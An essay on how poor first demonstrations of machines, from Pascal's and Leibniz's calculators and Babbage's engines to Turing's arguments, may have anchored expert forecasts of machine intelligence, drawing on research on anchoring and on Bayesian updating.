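# How early poor demonstrations shape expert forecasts of machine intelligence

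## What a poor first demonstration tells a forecaster

Forecasts of machine intelligence are statements about what machines will be able to do, and by when. People have made them since long before the electronic computer, usually with some existing machine in view, and the existing machine has often worked badly. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The course was about 140 miles long. No vehicle finished, and the one that got furthest, a converted Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, stopped after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 DARPA held the race again, over 132 miles of desert, and five vehicles reached the end. (Driverless taxis on city streets took about another fifteen years, so the second race was not a perfect guide either.)

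An expert making a forecast on the evening of the first race should have given some weight to the result of seven miles out of 140. It is hard to say how much, and hard to tell afterwards whether a particular expert gave it too much, gave it the right amount, or would have made the same forecast without it.

Here, a forecast is a claim about a future capability that later events can confirm or contradict, preferably one with a date or probability attached. An early poor demonstration is a machine's first public showing, test or task score that falls well short of the human standard or its maker's claims. Anchoring is letting a starting value influence a later estimate more than the evidence it provides justifies. Under-updating is changing a belief less than new evidence warrants. Someone who added fifty years to a forecast for driverless vehicles because of those seven miles was probably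 anchoring. Someone who kept the same date after the second race was under-updating, whatever the original basis for that date.

A demonstration shows how well a system performs now. A forecast also requires knowing how fast performance is improving, which a single demonstration cannot show. In a hypothetical example, one machine solves 20 percent of a set of problems and gains one percentage point a year, while another solves 5 percent and doubles its score every year. A judge who sees both today will prefer the first, but three years later the first will solve 23 percent and the second 40 percent.

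People seem to predict that future performance will match current performance. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a study in which subjects read descriptions of a student teacher giving a single practice lesson. Some subjects rated the lesson on a percentile scale. Others predicted, on the same kind of scale, where the teacher would stand five years later. The two sets of answers were identical, so a poor lesson led to an equally poor prediction, although the subjects surely knew that one lesson is weak evidence about a career.

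Tversky and Kahneman also described regression toward the mean. If the ten children who did worst on a test take an equivalent test, they will usually do somewhat better, because part of their first result was bad luck. A machine that fails badly at its first demonstration may do better at its second for the same reason, and a forecaster who treats the whole improvement as the rate of progress will be too optimistic.

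### The evidence for anchoring

The best-known anchoring experiment comes from the same 1974 article. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. The subject said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to an estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 percent among people who started from 10 and 45 percent among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

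A simple formula makes the size of the effect easier to discuss. Write the final estimate as

F = wA + (1 − w)E

where A is the anchor, E is the estimate that the evidence supports, and w is the unwarranted weight on the anchor. If w is 0 the anchor does nothing, and if w is 1 the person just repeats it. Nobody can observe E directly. But when an experimenter assigns a high anchor to one group and a low anchor to another at random, E should be about the same in both, and subtracting one group's estimate from the other's removes it. What is left is

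w = (F_high − F_low) / (A_high − A_low)

which psychologists call the anchoring index. For the wheel of fortune it comes to (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Carry that over to an invented machine that scores 5 out of 100 at its first test, when everything known about it supports a forecast of 60 in five years' time. A forecaster with the same w would say about 40.

The term w covers only the weight that the anchor does not deserve. A machine's first score carries information about the machine, and that information belongs in E. Tversky and Kahneman did not need this distinction because their anchors came from a wheel of fortune, which carries no information about the United Nations.

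Another of their experiments looks more like technological forecasting. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. The median answer was 512 in the first group and 2,250 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320. The researchers' explanation is that the students worked out the first few steps and then adjusted too little for the rest. That would explain why the group that started with the small numbers did worse, falling short by a factor of nearly 80. Anyone who extrapolates a compounding process from its first steps faces a similar problem, though usually with more time to work on it.

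Many famous effects in psychology have failed to replicate, but anchoring has mostly held up. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) reran 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. To test anchoring, they used four questions from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman rather than the wheel. The questions covered facts such as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States, and participants were told that the answer lay above or below some extreme number. The effect appeared clearly, with a larger effect size than in the original. A LessWrong review, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, went back to the raw answers and found that they had shifted less than in 1995, so the larger effect size may come from how the two studies calculated it.

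*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the broadest meta-analysis, covers 2,601 effect sizes and puts the average difference between high-anchor and low-anchor groups at about 0.8 standard deviations. That is large by the standards of psychology, and it stays large after corrections for publication bias. But the results vary a great deal between studies, and the effect shrinks or vanishes in some conditions, including when the anchor comes from a random number. This is a problem for the wheel of fortune experiment, which relied on the number looking random. The LessWrong review describes two experiments in which people watched dice produce a price and then said what they would sell a product for; neither found anchoring. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies on buying and selling prices, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. Anchoring also doesn't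 seem to work with numbers that people never consciously notice. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, records two close replications that failed.

A machine's first score is not a random number, though. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that anchors had a stronger effect when they were more extreme or more informative about the answer. A first score near zero is extreme and looks informative, so it should anchor people strongly. But an informative number deserves some weight, and the LessWrong review raises this objection to the whole literature. When an experimenter asks whether Everest is taller than some figure, a sensible person may assume that the figure is not absurd and lean towards it. The review adds that the effect was large for daily births, about which most people know nothing,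 and small for the distance from San Francisco to New York, about which they know something. Bayesian reasoning, which combines prior belief with new evidence, would produce the same pattern. So an experiment with plausible anchors can overstate w, because it counts some reasonable inference as bias.

### Anchoring among experts

Forecasts of machine intelligence usually come from experts, and experts are also susceptible to anchoring, the pull of an initial figure on a later estimate. The cleanest measurement of this comes from property valuation. Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, sent 170 Polish valuers, brokers, managers and academics a description of a flat that included a "proposed" price of either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty. Five specialists who saw no proposed price had valued the flat at 217,000 złoty on average. The mean valuation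 was 195,882 złoty in the low-price group and 267,508 in the high-price group. The difference between these means was 46 percent of the difference between the proposed prices, a ratio called the anchoring index. Neither education nor years in the business was associated with greater accuracy. Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67 percent among professional estate agents.

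Those figures are best read as upper limits on w. Sellers do not usually choose prices arbitrarily, so a proposed price gives a valuer some information, and it is reasonable for the valuer to move somewhat towards it.

That excuse does not apply when the number comes from dice. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), experienced legal professionals chose a sentence after hearing a demand for a particular term. In one study the participants set the demand themselves by throwing dice, and their sentences still moved towards it. Expertise did not reduce the effect. A high demand also made incriminating arguments come to mind more easily, so people who began with a high number ended up with good-sounding reasons for a high number. It is not clear how to reconcile this with the dice experiments on selling prices.

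Wider surveys are a little more favorable to experts. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found clear anchoring, of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without. It found some signs of publication bias, and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise changes the size of the effect. In the preregistered metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question anchored less.

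Experts can still anchor, though real knowledge of the quantity they are estimating probably helps. Anchoring tends to be strong when people lack that knowledge, and even specialists have rather little of it when they make long-range forecasts. None of these professionals was predicting what a machine would do in twenty years, and nobody has measured w for that task. The closest evidence comes from later experiments in which people judged an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

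### How much a failure should count

To call a forecast anchored, we need some idea of what an unanchored forecaster would have said. We can get this from Bayes' rule. An unanchored forecaster would start with the odds they gave one hypothesis over another before the observation, then multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under the first hypothesis than under the second. The result is the odds they should hold afterwards.

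Here is an invented example. A technology is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. If it is going to advance fast, its first demonstration will be poor with probability 0.80, because first machines are usually crude. If it is going to advance slowly, the first demonstration will be poor with probability 0.95. The demonstration takes place and it is poor. Then

P(fast | poor) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.400 / 0.875 ≈ 0.46

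The failure lowers the probability of fast progress from 50 percent to about 46. Even a very embarrassing failure provides little evidence for one hypothesis over the other if the machine was likely to fail under both.

Now change one number. Suppose that a technology on the fast path would give a poor first demonstration only 20 percent of the time, perhaps because its makers have already tested every part and only the assembly is new. Then

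P(fast | poor) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.100 / 0.575 ≈ 0.17

The same failure is now strong evidence, and a forecaster who drops from 50 percent to 17 is reasoning correctly. It would take about nine poor demonstrations of the first kind to lower the forecast that much, and only if they were independent. In practice they seldom are, because a machine that lacks a needed part will fail for that reason every time.

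In the first set of numbers, a good first demonstration has probability 0.20 on the fast path and 0.05 on the slow one, so it would have raised the probability of "fast" from 50 percent to 80 percent. When early failure is normal, a success is much more informative than a failure. A forecaster who watches a run of failures may feel better informed after each one, but learns little from it.

Tversky and Kahneman give reasons to doubt that people do this calculation well. Their subjects estimated the probability that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer, knowing that he came from a group with 70 percent engineers or, in another version, 30 percent. With no description of the man, they used those percentages correctly. With a description that contained no relevant information, they ignored the percentages and said 50 percent in both versions. A forecaster who sees an early failure with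 a likelihood ratio near one could likewise ignore what they know about comparable technologies.

The same article also reports the opposite error, which psychologists call conservatism: people update too little on evidence. In a typical problem, an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other, and either colour is equally likely to be the majority. Someone draws 20 balls and gets 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so the four extra reds make the odds 16 to 1. People's estimates in such problems are far less extreme. If both findings carry over to technology, we would expect experts to give too much weight to a poor first demonstration and then too little to the improving results that follow. This is a guess from laboratory tasks, but it can be compared with the historical record.

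### Four explanations for pessimism after a failure

When an expert sees a machine fail and then predicts that such machines will not amount to much, there are four possible explanations. The expert may have anchored on the failure, an explanation that is especially tempting if the machines later succeed. The expert may instead have reasoned soundly from the failure, or may be reacting to broken promises. Or the failure may have led funders to withdraw, and the lack of money then made the prediction come true.

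An anchored forecast depends on where the forecaster started. Suppose two experts have read the same results, but one first saw the machine in its worst year and the other first saw it two years later. Their forecasts should agree. If the first expert remains gloomier and can't point to any evidence that the second lacks, anchoring is the likely reason. Another sign of anchoring is a forecast that hardly changes as the machine improves. An expert who can give arguments for a forecast may still be anchored, because an anchor brings supporting arguments to mind, as the sentencing experiments show.

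An argument that makes specific claims that could turn out to be wrong is evidence of sound inference. An expert who understands why a machine failed should be able to say which repairs will not help, which other machines will fail in the same way, and what result would prove the diagnosis wrong. Someone who knew the diagnosis but had never seen the demonstration should reach much the same forecast. Whether the forecast came true is a weaker test of the inference than it seems. In the worked example, the correct answer was 46 percent, and a person who gave it was right to do so even if progress then turned out to be fast.

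Broken promises can also make forecasters pessimistic, but in that case the pessimism should grow with the gap between what the makers claimed and what the machine did. If two machines perform equally well, the one whose makers promised more should get the worse forecast. The disappointment comes when a deadline passes, and the original demonstration may even have been a success that somebody oversold. This reaction is partly reasonable, since three missed deadlines are good evidence that a maker will miss the fourth. But they are evidence about the maker's reliability, and only indirectly about what the technology can do.

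Unlike the other explanations, loss of funding explains why a pessimistic forecast looked right afterwards, so it can operate alongside any of them. An expert condemns a line of research, the sponsor withdraws, the work stops, and ten years later there is nothing to show. Detecting this requires a laboratory or country where funding continued. If work there also stalled, the forecast was probably right on its merits. If it kept improving, the cuts caused much of the lack of progress elsewhere, which is then no evidence that the pessimist understood the machine.

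Measuring how far a poor demonstration changed an expert's opinion requires a dated opinion from before the demonstration as well as one from after it. If the earlier opinion is just as pessimistic as the later one, the expert's doubts came from somewhere else and the demonstration probably played no part.

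## Calculating machines and their judges, 1642–1878

Calculating machines provide some of the oldest written judgements of this kind. Blaise Pascal completed an adding machine in 1642, hoping to spare his father the long sums of tax work. Other inventors followed for two centuries, and several people who examined their machines wrote down what they expected of them and why. Matthew Jones, in *Reckoning with Matter*, follows the inventors from Pascal to Charles Babbage and concludes that they all failed. In a passage quoted in the New York Journal of Books's review, he says one reason is that they all underestimated how hard it would be to make a machine carry digits.

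### Why carrying was the hard part

An adding machine has one wheel for each digit of a number, and each wheel has ten positions, 0 to 9. Adding 3 means turning a wheel three steps. The wheels turn independently except when one passes from 9 to 0. The wheel on its left must then move one step, which is called the carry.

Clockmakers already knew how to make one wheel drive another at a tenth of its speed, but Whipple (1914) explained in *Calculating Machines* why this does not work in a calculating machine. A clock's hands move continuously, so at eighteen minutes past three the hour hand stands between 3 and 4. In a calculating machine, each wheel must show one whole figure so that a person can read the number. The tens wheel must therefore stand still while the units wheel turns from 0 to 9, then jump a full step as the units wheel returns to 0. This means the two wheels cannot stay in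 gear, and a mechanism has to connect them briefly and then release them.

Now add 1 to 9999. The units wheel goes to 0 and pushes the tens wheel, which already stands at 9, so it goes to 0 as well and pushes the hundreds wheel, and so on:

09999 → 09990 → 09900 → 09000 → 00000 → 10000

Adding a single unit can move five wheels. If each wheel has one long tooth that catches its neighbour, all five move together, and the finger on the units wheel must supply all the force. According to the Whipple Museum's *Mechanical Calculation*, carrying across many places took more force than a hand could provide. Looseness between the wheels also adds up. If each wheel passes on only 95 percent of the movement it receives, the last wheel gets about 81 percent of a step after four handovers and stops between two figures.

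Pascal's answer was a falling weight. He put a weighted lever between each wheel and the next. As the units wheel turned towards 9, pins on the wheel lifted the lever a little at a time. When the wheel passed from 9 to 0 the lever slipped off its pin and fell, and a catch on its end knocked the tens wheel forward one step. The force for the carry came from the weight, which earlier turns of the wheel had already raised. With 9999 on the dials, all four weights are up. One step of the units wheel drops its weight, the fall moves the tens wheel, the tens wheel drops its own weight, and the carries run along the row one after another. The catch could push in only one direction, so the wheels could not run backwards and the user had to subtract by adding. (To take away 644 on a six-figure machine, add 999,356 and ignore the 1 that runs off the left-hand end. Whipple knew of machines that still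 worked this way in 1914.)

Pascal's user entered one digit at a time, so each run of carries could finish before the next began. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted to add all the digits of a number with one turn of a crank, so that seven turns would multiply the number by 7. His device for this, the stepped drum, is a cylinder with nine teeth of different lengths. A small wheel slides along beside the drum, and its position determines how many teeth it meets, such as three for the digit 3. The drum was a good idea, and manufacturers were still using it in 1914.

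When all the wheels add at once, though, some carries appear late. Whipple's example is 57,447 + 21,586. Before any carrying, the wheels show 78,923. Two carries are due, one to the 2 and one to the 9. When the 9 turns to 0, it produces another carry, to the 8, and the answer becomes 79,033. Leibniz's machine seems to have failed at these late carries. Morar (2014), in *Reinventing machines*, reports that Leibniz gave each carry a five-sided wheel to show whether it had gone through, which suggests that carries often had not. Some scholars think he expected the user to finish the carrying by hand. In 1714, two years before his death, Leibniz explained in a letter that the wheels had to sit so evenly that any one would fit any other, and that Germany lacked workmen skilled enough to manage it.

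### Petit on Pascal and Hooke on Leibniz

In September 1646 Pierre Petit, an engineer to the French king, called Pascal's machine the most important aid to arithmetic since logarithms, but he feared that its use would "never become common". He wrote that it took a good watchmaker to build one and a good arithmetician to use it. Another contemporary noted that only one craftsman in Rouen could make the machine, and only with Pascal in the room. Sir Balthasar Gerbier, describing it in 1648, gave the price as 50 pistoles and recommended continuing to calculate in the ordinary way. Jones thinks Petit predicted correctly. The machines ended up in collectors' cabinets and libraries rather than in the government offices and trading houses Pascal had hoped for.

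Petit was judging a machine that worked, so no poor result could have misled him. He based his judgment on its cost and the skill needed to build and use it. By that reasoning, a machine that ordinary workmen could build and ordinary clerks could use would prove him wrong, but nobody sold one for about two hundred years.

Leibniz showed the Royal Society in London an unfinished model on 1 February 1673 (22 January in the old calendar England still used). A craftsman in Paris had made it of wood, according to the French history site Savoirs. It could multiply imperfectly but could not carry. It may not have had a stepped drum either, since Morar finds that Leibniz mentioned a wheel with unequal teeth in 1677, apparently as an improvement on an earlier device.

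Robert Hooke, who ran the Society's experiments, examined the model closely. On 7 May he read the Society his paper *Concerning Arithmetick Instruments*, which Thomas Birch printed in full in *The History of the Royal Society* (1757). Hooke thought machines in general were worthless for addition and subtraction, because a person can write numbers down in half the time it takes to set them on an instrument. It is also easy to look for a mistake in written figures, whereas the user of an instrument has to do the whole sum again. He recommended printed tables for squares, cubes and roots. For multiplication he preferred the numbered rods that John Napier had invented earlier in the century, which a printer could produce cheaply on strips of parchment.

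Hooke wrote of Leibniz's machine that he "could not perceive it ever to be of any great use". He objected that its many parts would make it expensive, bulky, hard to put in order and very likely to go out of order again, and that nobody could check an answer except by repeating the calculation. He did approve of its purpose, which was to produce products and quotients directly, as the instrument made by his countryman Sir Samuel Morland could not. He then announced that he was having his own instrument made. He said it would do everything the German one did, with less than a tenth of the parts and in less than a twentieth of the space, and would let one man do the work of more than twenty.

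That announcement makes it unlikely that a bad demonstration had turned Hooke against calculating machines. He was criticizing a rival's machine, and he had an interest in doing so. If the model's poor performance had formed his opinion, he would probably have mentioned the missing carry, but he did not. He complained about the number of parts, an objection that would also have applied to a finished machine. The Society as a whole was not put off either, and elected Leibniz unanimously in April.

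Hooke's remarks on addition were fair for the instruments of 1673, which were slow to set and left no record to check. But he wrongly assumed these faults were permanent and applied his remarks to "any instrument whatsoever". By 1914 Whipple could describe the Comptometer, on which the user added by pressing keys instead of slowly setting numbers, and the Burroughs machine, which printed a record that could be checked.

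Leibniz meanwhile went on describing his machine as working and wonderfully useful. Morar concludes that it was never either, because Leibniz never finished it. He had agreed on a three-week job with a Paris clockmaker, Ollivier, but the work went on for about forty years. One correspondent politely asked him to send the machine he had said was perfect, and reminded him that he had promised it to the Royal Society. From the late twentieth century on, enthusiasts built replicas to show that the design had worked after all. Morar replies that a replica made with modern materials mostly shows what the original lacked.

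Inventors seem to have become more interested in calculating machines after Leibniz's failure, which suggests that an oversold machine does not always sour expert opinion. Philipp Matthäus Hahn and Johann Müller built calculating machines in Germany later in the eighteenth century, and Charles Stanhope built one in England. The New York Journal of Books reviewer suggests that the failure of such a famous man made the problem more tempting.

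### Babbage's Difference Engine

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, wanted to build a machine to calculate and print mathematical tables. Navigators and astronomers depended on these tables, and people made mistakes calculating, copying and typesetting them. His Difference Engine used a method that needs only addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences increase by 2 each time. Adding 2 to 9 gives 11, and adding 11 to 25 gives the next square, 36. The same method works for any polynomial of degree n, because its differences become constant at the nth level. Logarithms do not come from a polynomial, but a polynomial can match them closely enough over a short range.

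The government advanced £1,500 in 1823, and Babbage expected to finish in two years, or three at most. In December 1828 the Treasury asked the Royal Society whether the machine would succeed. The Society appointed a committee that included several civil engineers and Babbage's friend John Herschel. Its members inspected the drawings, the tools and the finished parts, and reported without hesitation that it would. Their optimistic forecast was the most clearly wrong of any in this history.

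In 1832 (early 1833, according to Babbage's son Henry), Babbage's toolmaker, Joseph Clement, assembled a working section of the engine. The Whipple Museum's *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine* puts the full design at nearly 25,000 parts. Henry Babbage (1888) recalled in *The Analytical Engine* that the section could even do some things his father had not designed it to do, which gave his father the idea for a more general machine. But Clement and Babbage fell out over money, Clement dismissed his workmen, and construction stopped on 10 April 1833. The government had spent about £17,000 by the time it gave up in 1842.

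The demonstration was good, even though the project failed. Someone who watched the section turn in 1833 had strong evidence that the method worked, but learned little about whether Babbage would finish the engine or whether anyone needed it. Henry Babbage, who was hardly neutral, later claimed in a memoir of his work on the engines that about £500 more would have completed the calculating part. Still, engineers at the Science Museum in London built Babbage's second, simpler Difference Engine to roughly the precision possible in his day, and in 1991 it calculated without error.

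In 1842 George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, told the Treasury that the engine was "useless" and advised it to abandon the project, which ended as a result. The Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy* describes his reasoning as credible but narrow, since he considered only the making of tables and mainly the practice of his own observatory at Greenwich. He asked what the country would get for its money even if the engine ran perfectly. Nils Selander in Sweden and Urbain Le Verrier in France came to the same conclusion, and neither had paid for Babbage's delays.

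The museum quotes Airy's remark that Babbage probably lived "in a sort of dream" about the engine's usefulness, and dates it to 1823. If that date is right, Airy doubted the engine nine years before the working section of 1832 and nineteen years before the final failure. But he was at most 22 in 1823, and nobody had much reason to ask his opinion, so the date could be a mistake.

Airy was also answering the case Babbage's supporters had made. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, shows that Babbage dwelt on new mathematics in his early papers, such as solving an equation by turning the handle until the result reaches zero. Then in 1834 the popular lecturer Dionysius Lardner published a long article that presented the engine as the cure for errors in tables. He had counted more than 3,700 admitted errors in 40 volumes. Swade thinks the article did Babbage fatal damage, because the engine's usefulness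 was easiest to dispute in table-making.

Maurice Wilkes, a computer pioneer who had joined the British Association's tables committee in 1938, could find no fault with the government's decision in 1842 to stop funding the Difference Engine. In *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines* (1991), he explains that the engine would have done only the last stage of the work, filling in values between others that somebody had already calculated by hand. Table-makers also had a simple way to find errors without an engine. If one entry in a table is too large by 1, the fourth differences around it are out by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1, a pattern that a practised eye will notice. Babbage and his friends seem not to have known how useful this was.

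### Did the failure hold back automatic calculation?

Work on difference engines continued outside Britain, which makes it possible to check the common claim that the British government delayed the computer by a century. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a father and son in Sweden, built a difference engine on Babbage's principle and finished it about ten years after work on his had stopped. It went to the Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York. A second engine went to the General Register Office in London, where William Farr used it for a volume of life tables published in 1864.

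Both engines worked as designed, and both soon fell out of use. Wilkes suggests that they did too few things to justify the trouble of running them. This supports Airy more strongly than Babbage's own failure does, because these machines worked and customers still lost interest. Demand did exist in a different form. In the 1930s L. J. Comrie, who ran the British Nautical Almanac Office, used differences to make tables on a six-register American accounting machine. That machine could also check existing tables, which the Difference Engine could not, and its makers had a market of bookkeepers who paid for it.

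Sales of ordinary calculators also grew during the years when Babbage's failure should have been discouraging people. Charles Xavier Thomas de Colmar sold the arithmometer, a desk machine with stepped drums. In 1873 Willgodt Odhner designed a cheaper machine suitable for mass production, which a German firm sold as the Brunsviga from 1892. These sales are weaker evidence than they seem, because desk machines could sell well even if automatic ones were long delayed. A desk calculator needs a person to direct every step, and as late as 1914 Whipple remarked that no machine on sale could do even a long multiplication by itself. He was still asking whether Babbage's engine had failed because "the need for it was imaginary".

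Babbage's failure could have caused a delay only by discouraging someone who would otherwise have built an automatic machine, and historians have had trouble identifying such a person. *The Little Engines that Could've* (Collier, 1970) draws on Babbage's manuscripts and concludes that he was neither influenced by earlier calculators nor influential on later ones. Wilkes calls the charge of delay "sheer nonsense" and does not count the Difference Engine among the computer's ancestors. According to the Whipple Museum, a fragment of the engine at Harvard may instead have inspired a later inventor, Howard Aiken, who developed the Harvard Mark I, an automatic calculator that the United States used in the Second World War.

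### The committee of 1878

The Difference Engine led to a more general machine, the Analytical Engine, which Babbage worked on from 1834 until he died in 1871. It had a "store" to hold numbers and a "mill" to operate on them, and it took its instructions from punched cards like those that controlled Jacquard's loom. To work out (ab + c)d, for instance, the operator would supply four cards for the numbers and three for the operations (multiply, add, multiply). Henry Babbage counted another fourteen cards to move numbers around the machine and send out the result.

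Carrying was again the main problem, this time because of speed. Multiplying by a 25-digit number takes about 112 additions on average, and if each one must allow time for a carry to pass through dozens of wheels in turn, the machine will spend most of its time carrying. In *The Analytical Engine*, a chapter of his memoirs, Charles Babbage called the carrying mechanism the most important part of the design and said he had drawn twenty or thirty versions of it. His solution, the "anticipating carriage", detected carries before making any. In Whipple's sum, where the wheels first show 78,923, it would detect that the 2 and the 9 were each due a carry, and it would link the 9 to the 8 because a carry into a 9 always causes another. One movement would then advance all three wheels. Henry Babbage reported in 1888 that a version for 29 figures existed and worked perfectly.

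In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered whether to build the whole engine. Its members included the mathematicians Arthur Cayley and William Clifford, and William Farr, who had used the Scheutz engine. The committee was generous about Babbage in its report, which Ptak (2019) transcribes from *Nature*. The members had no doubt that a working Analytical Engine would be useful, and thought it would make calculations practical that were then near the limits of human endurance. But they advised the Association, "not without reluctance", to do nothing towards building it.

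Their reason was the state of the design. Apart from a small piece of the mill there was nothing to test, and a workshop could not have used most of the drawings. The committee could not say whether the engine would run smoothly, how strong it would be or how long it would last. It would have been surprised by a tender below £10,000, but not by one three or four times as high. Even the money for completing the drawings might be wasted, since the design possibly needed "some further invention". As it stood, the engine was "not more than a theoretical possibility". The members suggested that two simpler machines based on it might be worth considering, one for multiplication and one for solving simultaneous equations.

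Airy had objected to a machine that would probably work, because he saw no use for it. The committee was unsure whether the engine would work, though it thought a working one would be very useful. Neither argued that the next engine would fail because the last one had. The committee also said what was missing, so later evidence could show whether it was right. It was right on one point, that some further invention was needed. According to Wilkes, Babbage's notebooks show that he struggled for the rest of his life with how a user would set up a problem. He had clear methods for arithmetic but never settled how to tell the engine to repeat a group of steps or choose between them.

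### What people inferred about thought

Some observers asked what a calculating machine showed about the mind, as well as whether it would be practical. Pascal wrote in his *Pensées* that the arithmetic machine came closer to thought than anything animals do but, unlike animals, did nothing to suggest a will. Leibniz went further, although his machine was less successful. In a manuscript that Morar quotes, he argued that it proved the human mind could transplant itself into lifeless matter. He added that if brass could imitate an operation of reason, people should find it easier to believe that God had put some appearance of mind into animals. His argument depended only on the machine's principle, so its failure to carry reliably did not weaken it.

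In his April 1836 essay "Maelzel's Chess-Player", Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could calculate but that no pure machine could play chess. Johann Maelzel was touring American cities with the Turk, a figure in Turkish dress that sat at a cabinet and played chess, usually well. Poe argued that a person must be controlling it. He accepted what he had read about Babbage's engine, because in arithmetic each step follows necessarily from the one before and the data fix the answer from the start. In chess, he reasoned, no move necessarily follows from the last, and nobody can predict what the opponent will do.

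Poe was right that the Turk had a chess player hidden inside, but he wrongly concluded that a machine could not play chess. A machine can play without knowing the whole course of a game in advance, as long as it has a rule that gives a reply to whatever position it meets. Babbage saw this and wrote in his 1864 memoirs that an automaton could play any game of skill. Poe's main argument was about the nature of machines, so a better performance by the Turk would not have answered it.

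Poe also argued from performance. The Turk sometimes lost, and he took this as evidence that it was not a machine. He reasoned that anyone who had discovered how to make a machine play chess could easily extend the principle until it won every game. In effect, he assigned zero probability to a real chess machine losing, so a single defeat was enough to rule one out, but the first chess programs lost constantly.

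Ada Lovelace, a mathematician and friend of Babbage, made the most famous remark of this kind in 1843, in her notes to a translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on the Analytical Engine. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow an analysis but not discover one. She was not belittling the engine, since elsewhere she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form. No engine had been built whose mistakes could have influenced her, so she reasoned entirely from Babbage's design. Better machinery would not have changed her conclusion, and when Alan Turing answered her in 1950, he had to dispute what it means to originate something.

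She introduced the remark by warning that people tend to overrate what seems remarkable in a new invention and then, when they find they expected too much, to undervalue what is really there.

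## Turing and Shannon on judging future machines by present ones, 1948–1963

Lovelace warned about new inventions in general. In 1948 the English mathematician Alan Turing argued more narrowly that people doubted machines could be intelligent partly because the machines they had known were so limited. He wrote this in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory, where he had designed a computer called the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE).

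Turing wrote that people usually assumed without argument that machinery could not show intelligent behaviour. He listed five reasons. People did not want rivals in intellectual power. Some thought it irreverent to try to build such machines. The machinery in use until about 1940 was very limited, which encouraged the belief that machines could do only simple and perhaps repetitive jobs. Results in mathematical logic, including one of his own, showed that any given machine must fail on some questions. Finally, any intelligence in a machine seemed to be only a reflection of its maker's.

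To illustrate the third reason, Turing quoted the novelist Dorothy Sayers, who wrote that a machine's nature is to do the same thing over and over for as long as it keeps going. She was writing about God and creation, and had no special knowledge of machines. The quotation is evidence that the attitude existed, but little evidence of how common it was among experts.

Turing replied briefly that the existence of machines such as ENIAC, an American electronic computer, at once refuted the crudest form of the objection. Such machines could go through immense numbers of operations without repetition if nothing broke down. For the ACE he put the number at about 10^60,000, which follows from the size of its memory. A store of N binary digits can be in 2^N different states, and a machine left to itself starts repeating once it returns to an earlier state. With 200,000 digits there are about 10^60,000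 states, so the machine must eventually repeat, but not within anyone's lifetime.

The reply refutes the idea that machines can only repeat themselves, but it does little to show that they could be intelligent, since a machine that only counts upwards also avoids repetition for a very long time. Turing addressed the subtler forms of the objection later in his report, where he suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine and that suitable training could organise an artificial one in a similar way.

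Turing was probably not the first to say that present machines are a poor guide to later ones. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar finds "no security" in the fact that machines have little consciousness now, since a mollusc has not much either. He asks readers to compare how far machines have come in a few hundred years with how slowly animals and plants change. He judges machines by their rate of improvement rather than, as most people did, by their current abilities. Turing referred to the book in his writings of 1950 and 1951. His contribution was to treat judging future machines by present ones as a cause of disbelief in machine intelligence, and to explain how people came to make this mistake.

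### The argument of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing devoted nearly half of the paper to answering objections, including a group he called "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who make these arguments accept that machines can do many things but insist that nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

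People usually offered no support for such claims, Turing wrote. He believed that most of them came from scientific induction, which means drawing a general conclusion from observed cases. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime.
2. They are ugly, each has a very limited purpose, each is useless for even a slightly different purpose, and none varies much in its behaviour.
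3. Therefore machines in general must have these properties.
4. Therefore no machine will ever do X.

Turing agreed that existing machines were limited, but not that they had to be. He thought many of their limits came from very small storage capacity, which he measured by counting the states a machine can be in and taking the logarithm to base 2. An adding machine with six wheels, each with ten positions, has a million states and so a capacity of about 20. The computer at Manchester University, which Turing was then programming, had a capacity of 174,380. He wrote that complaining about a machine's lack of diversity of behaviour was just a way of complaining about its lack of storage, and that until recently a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

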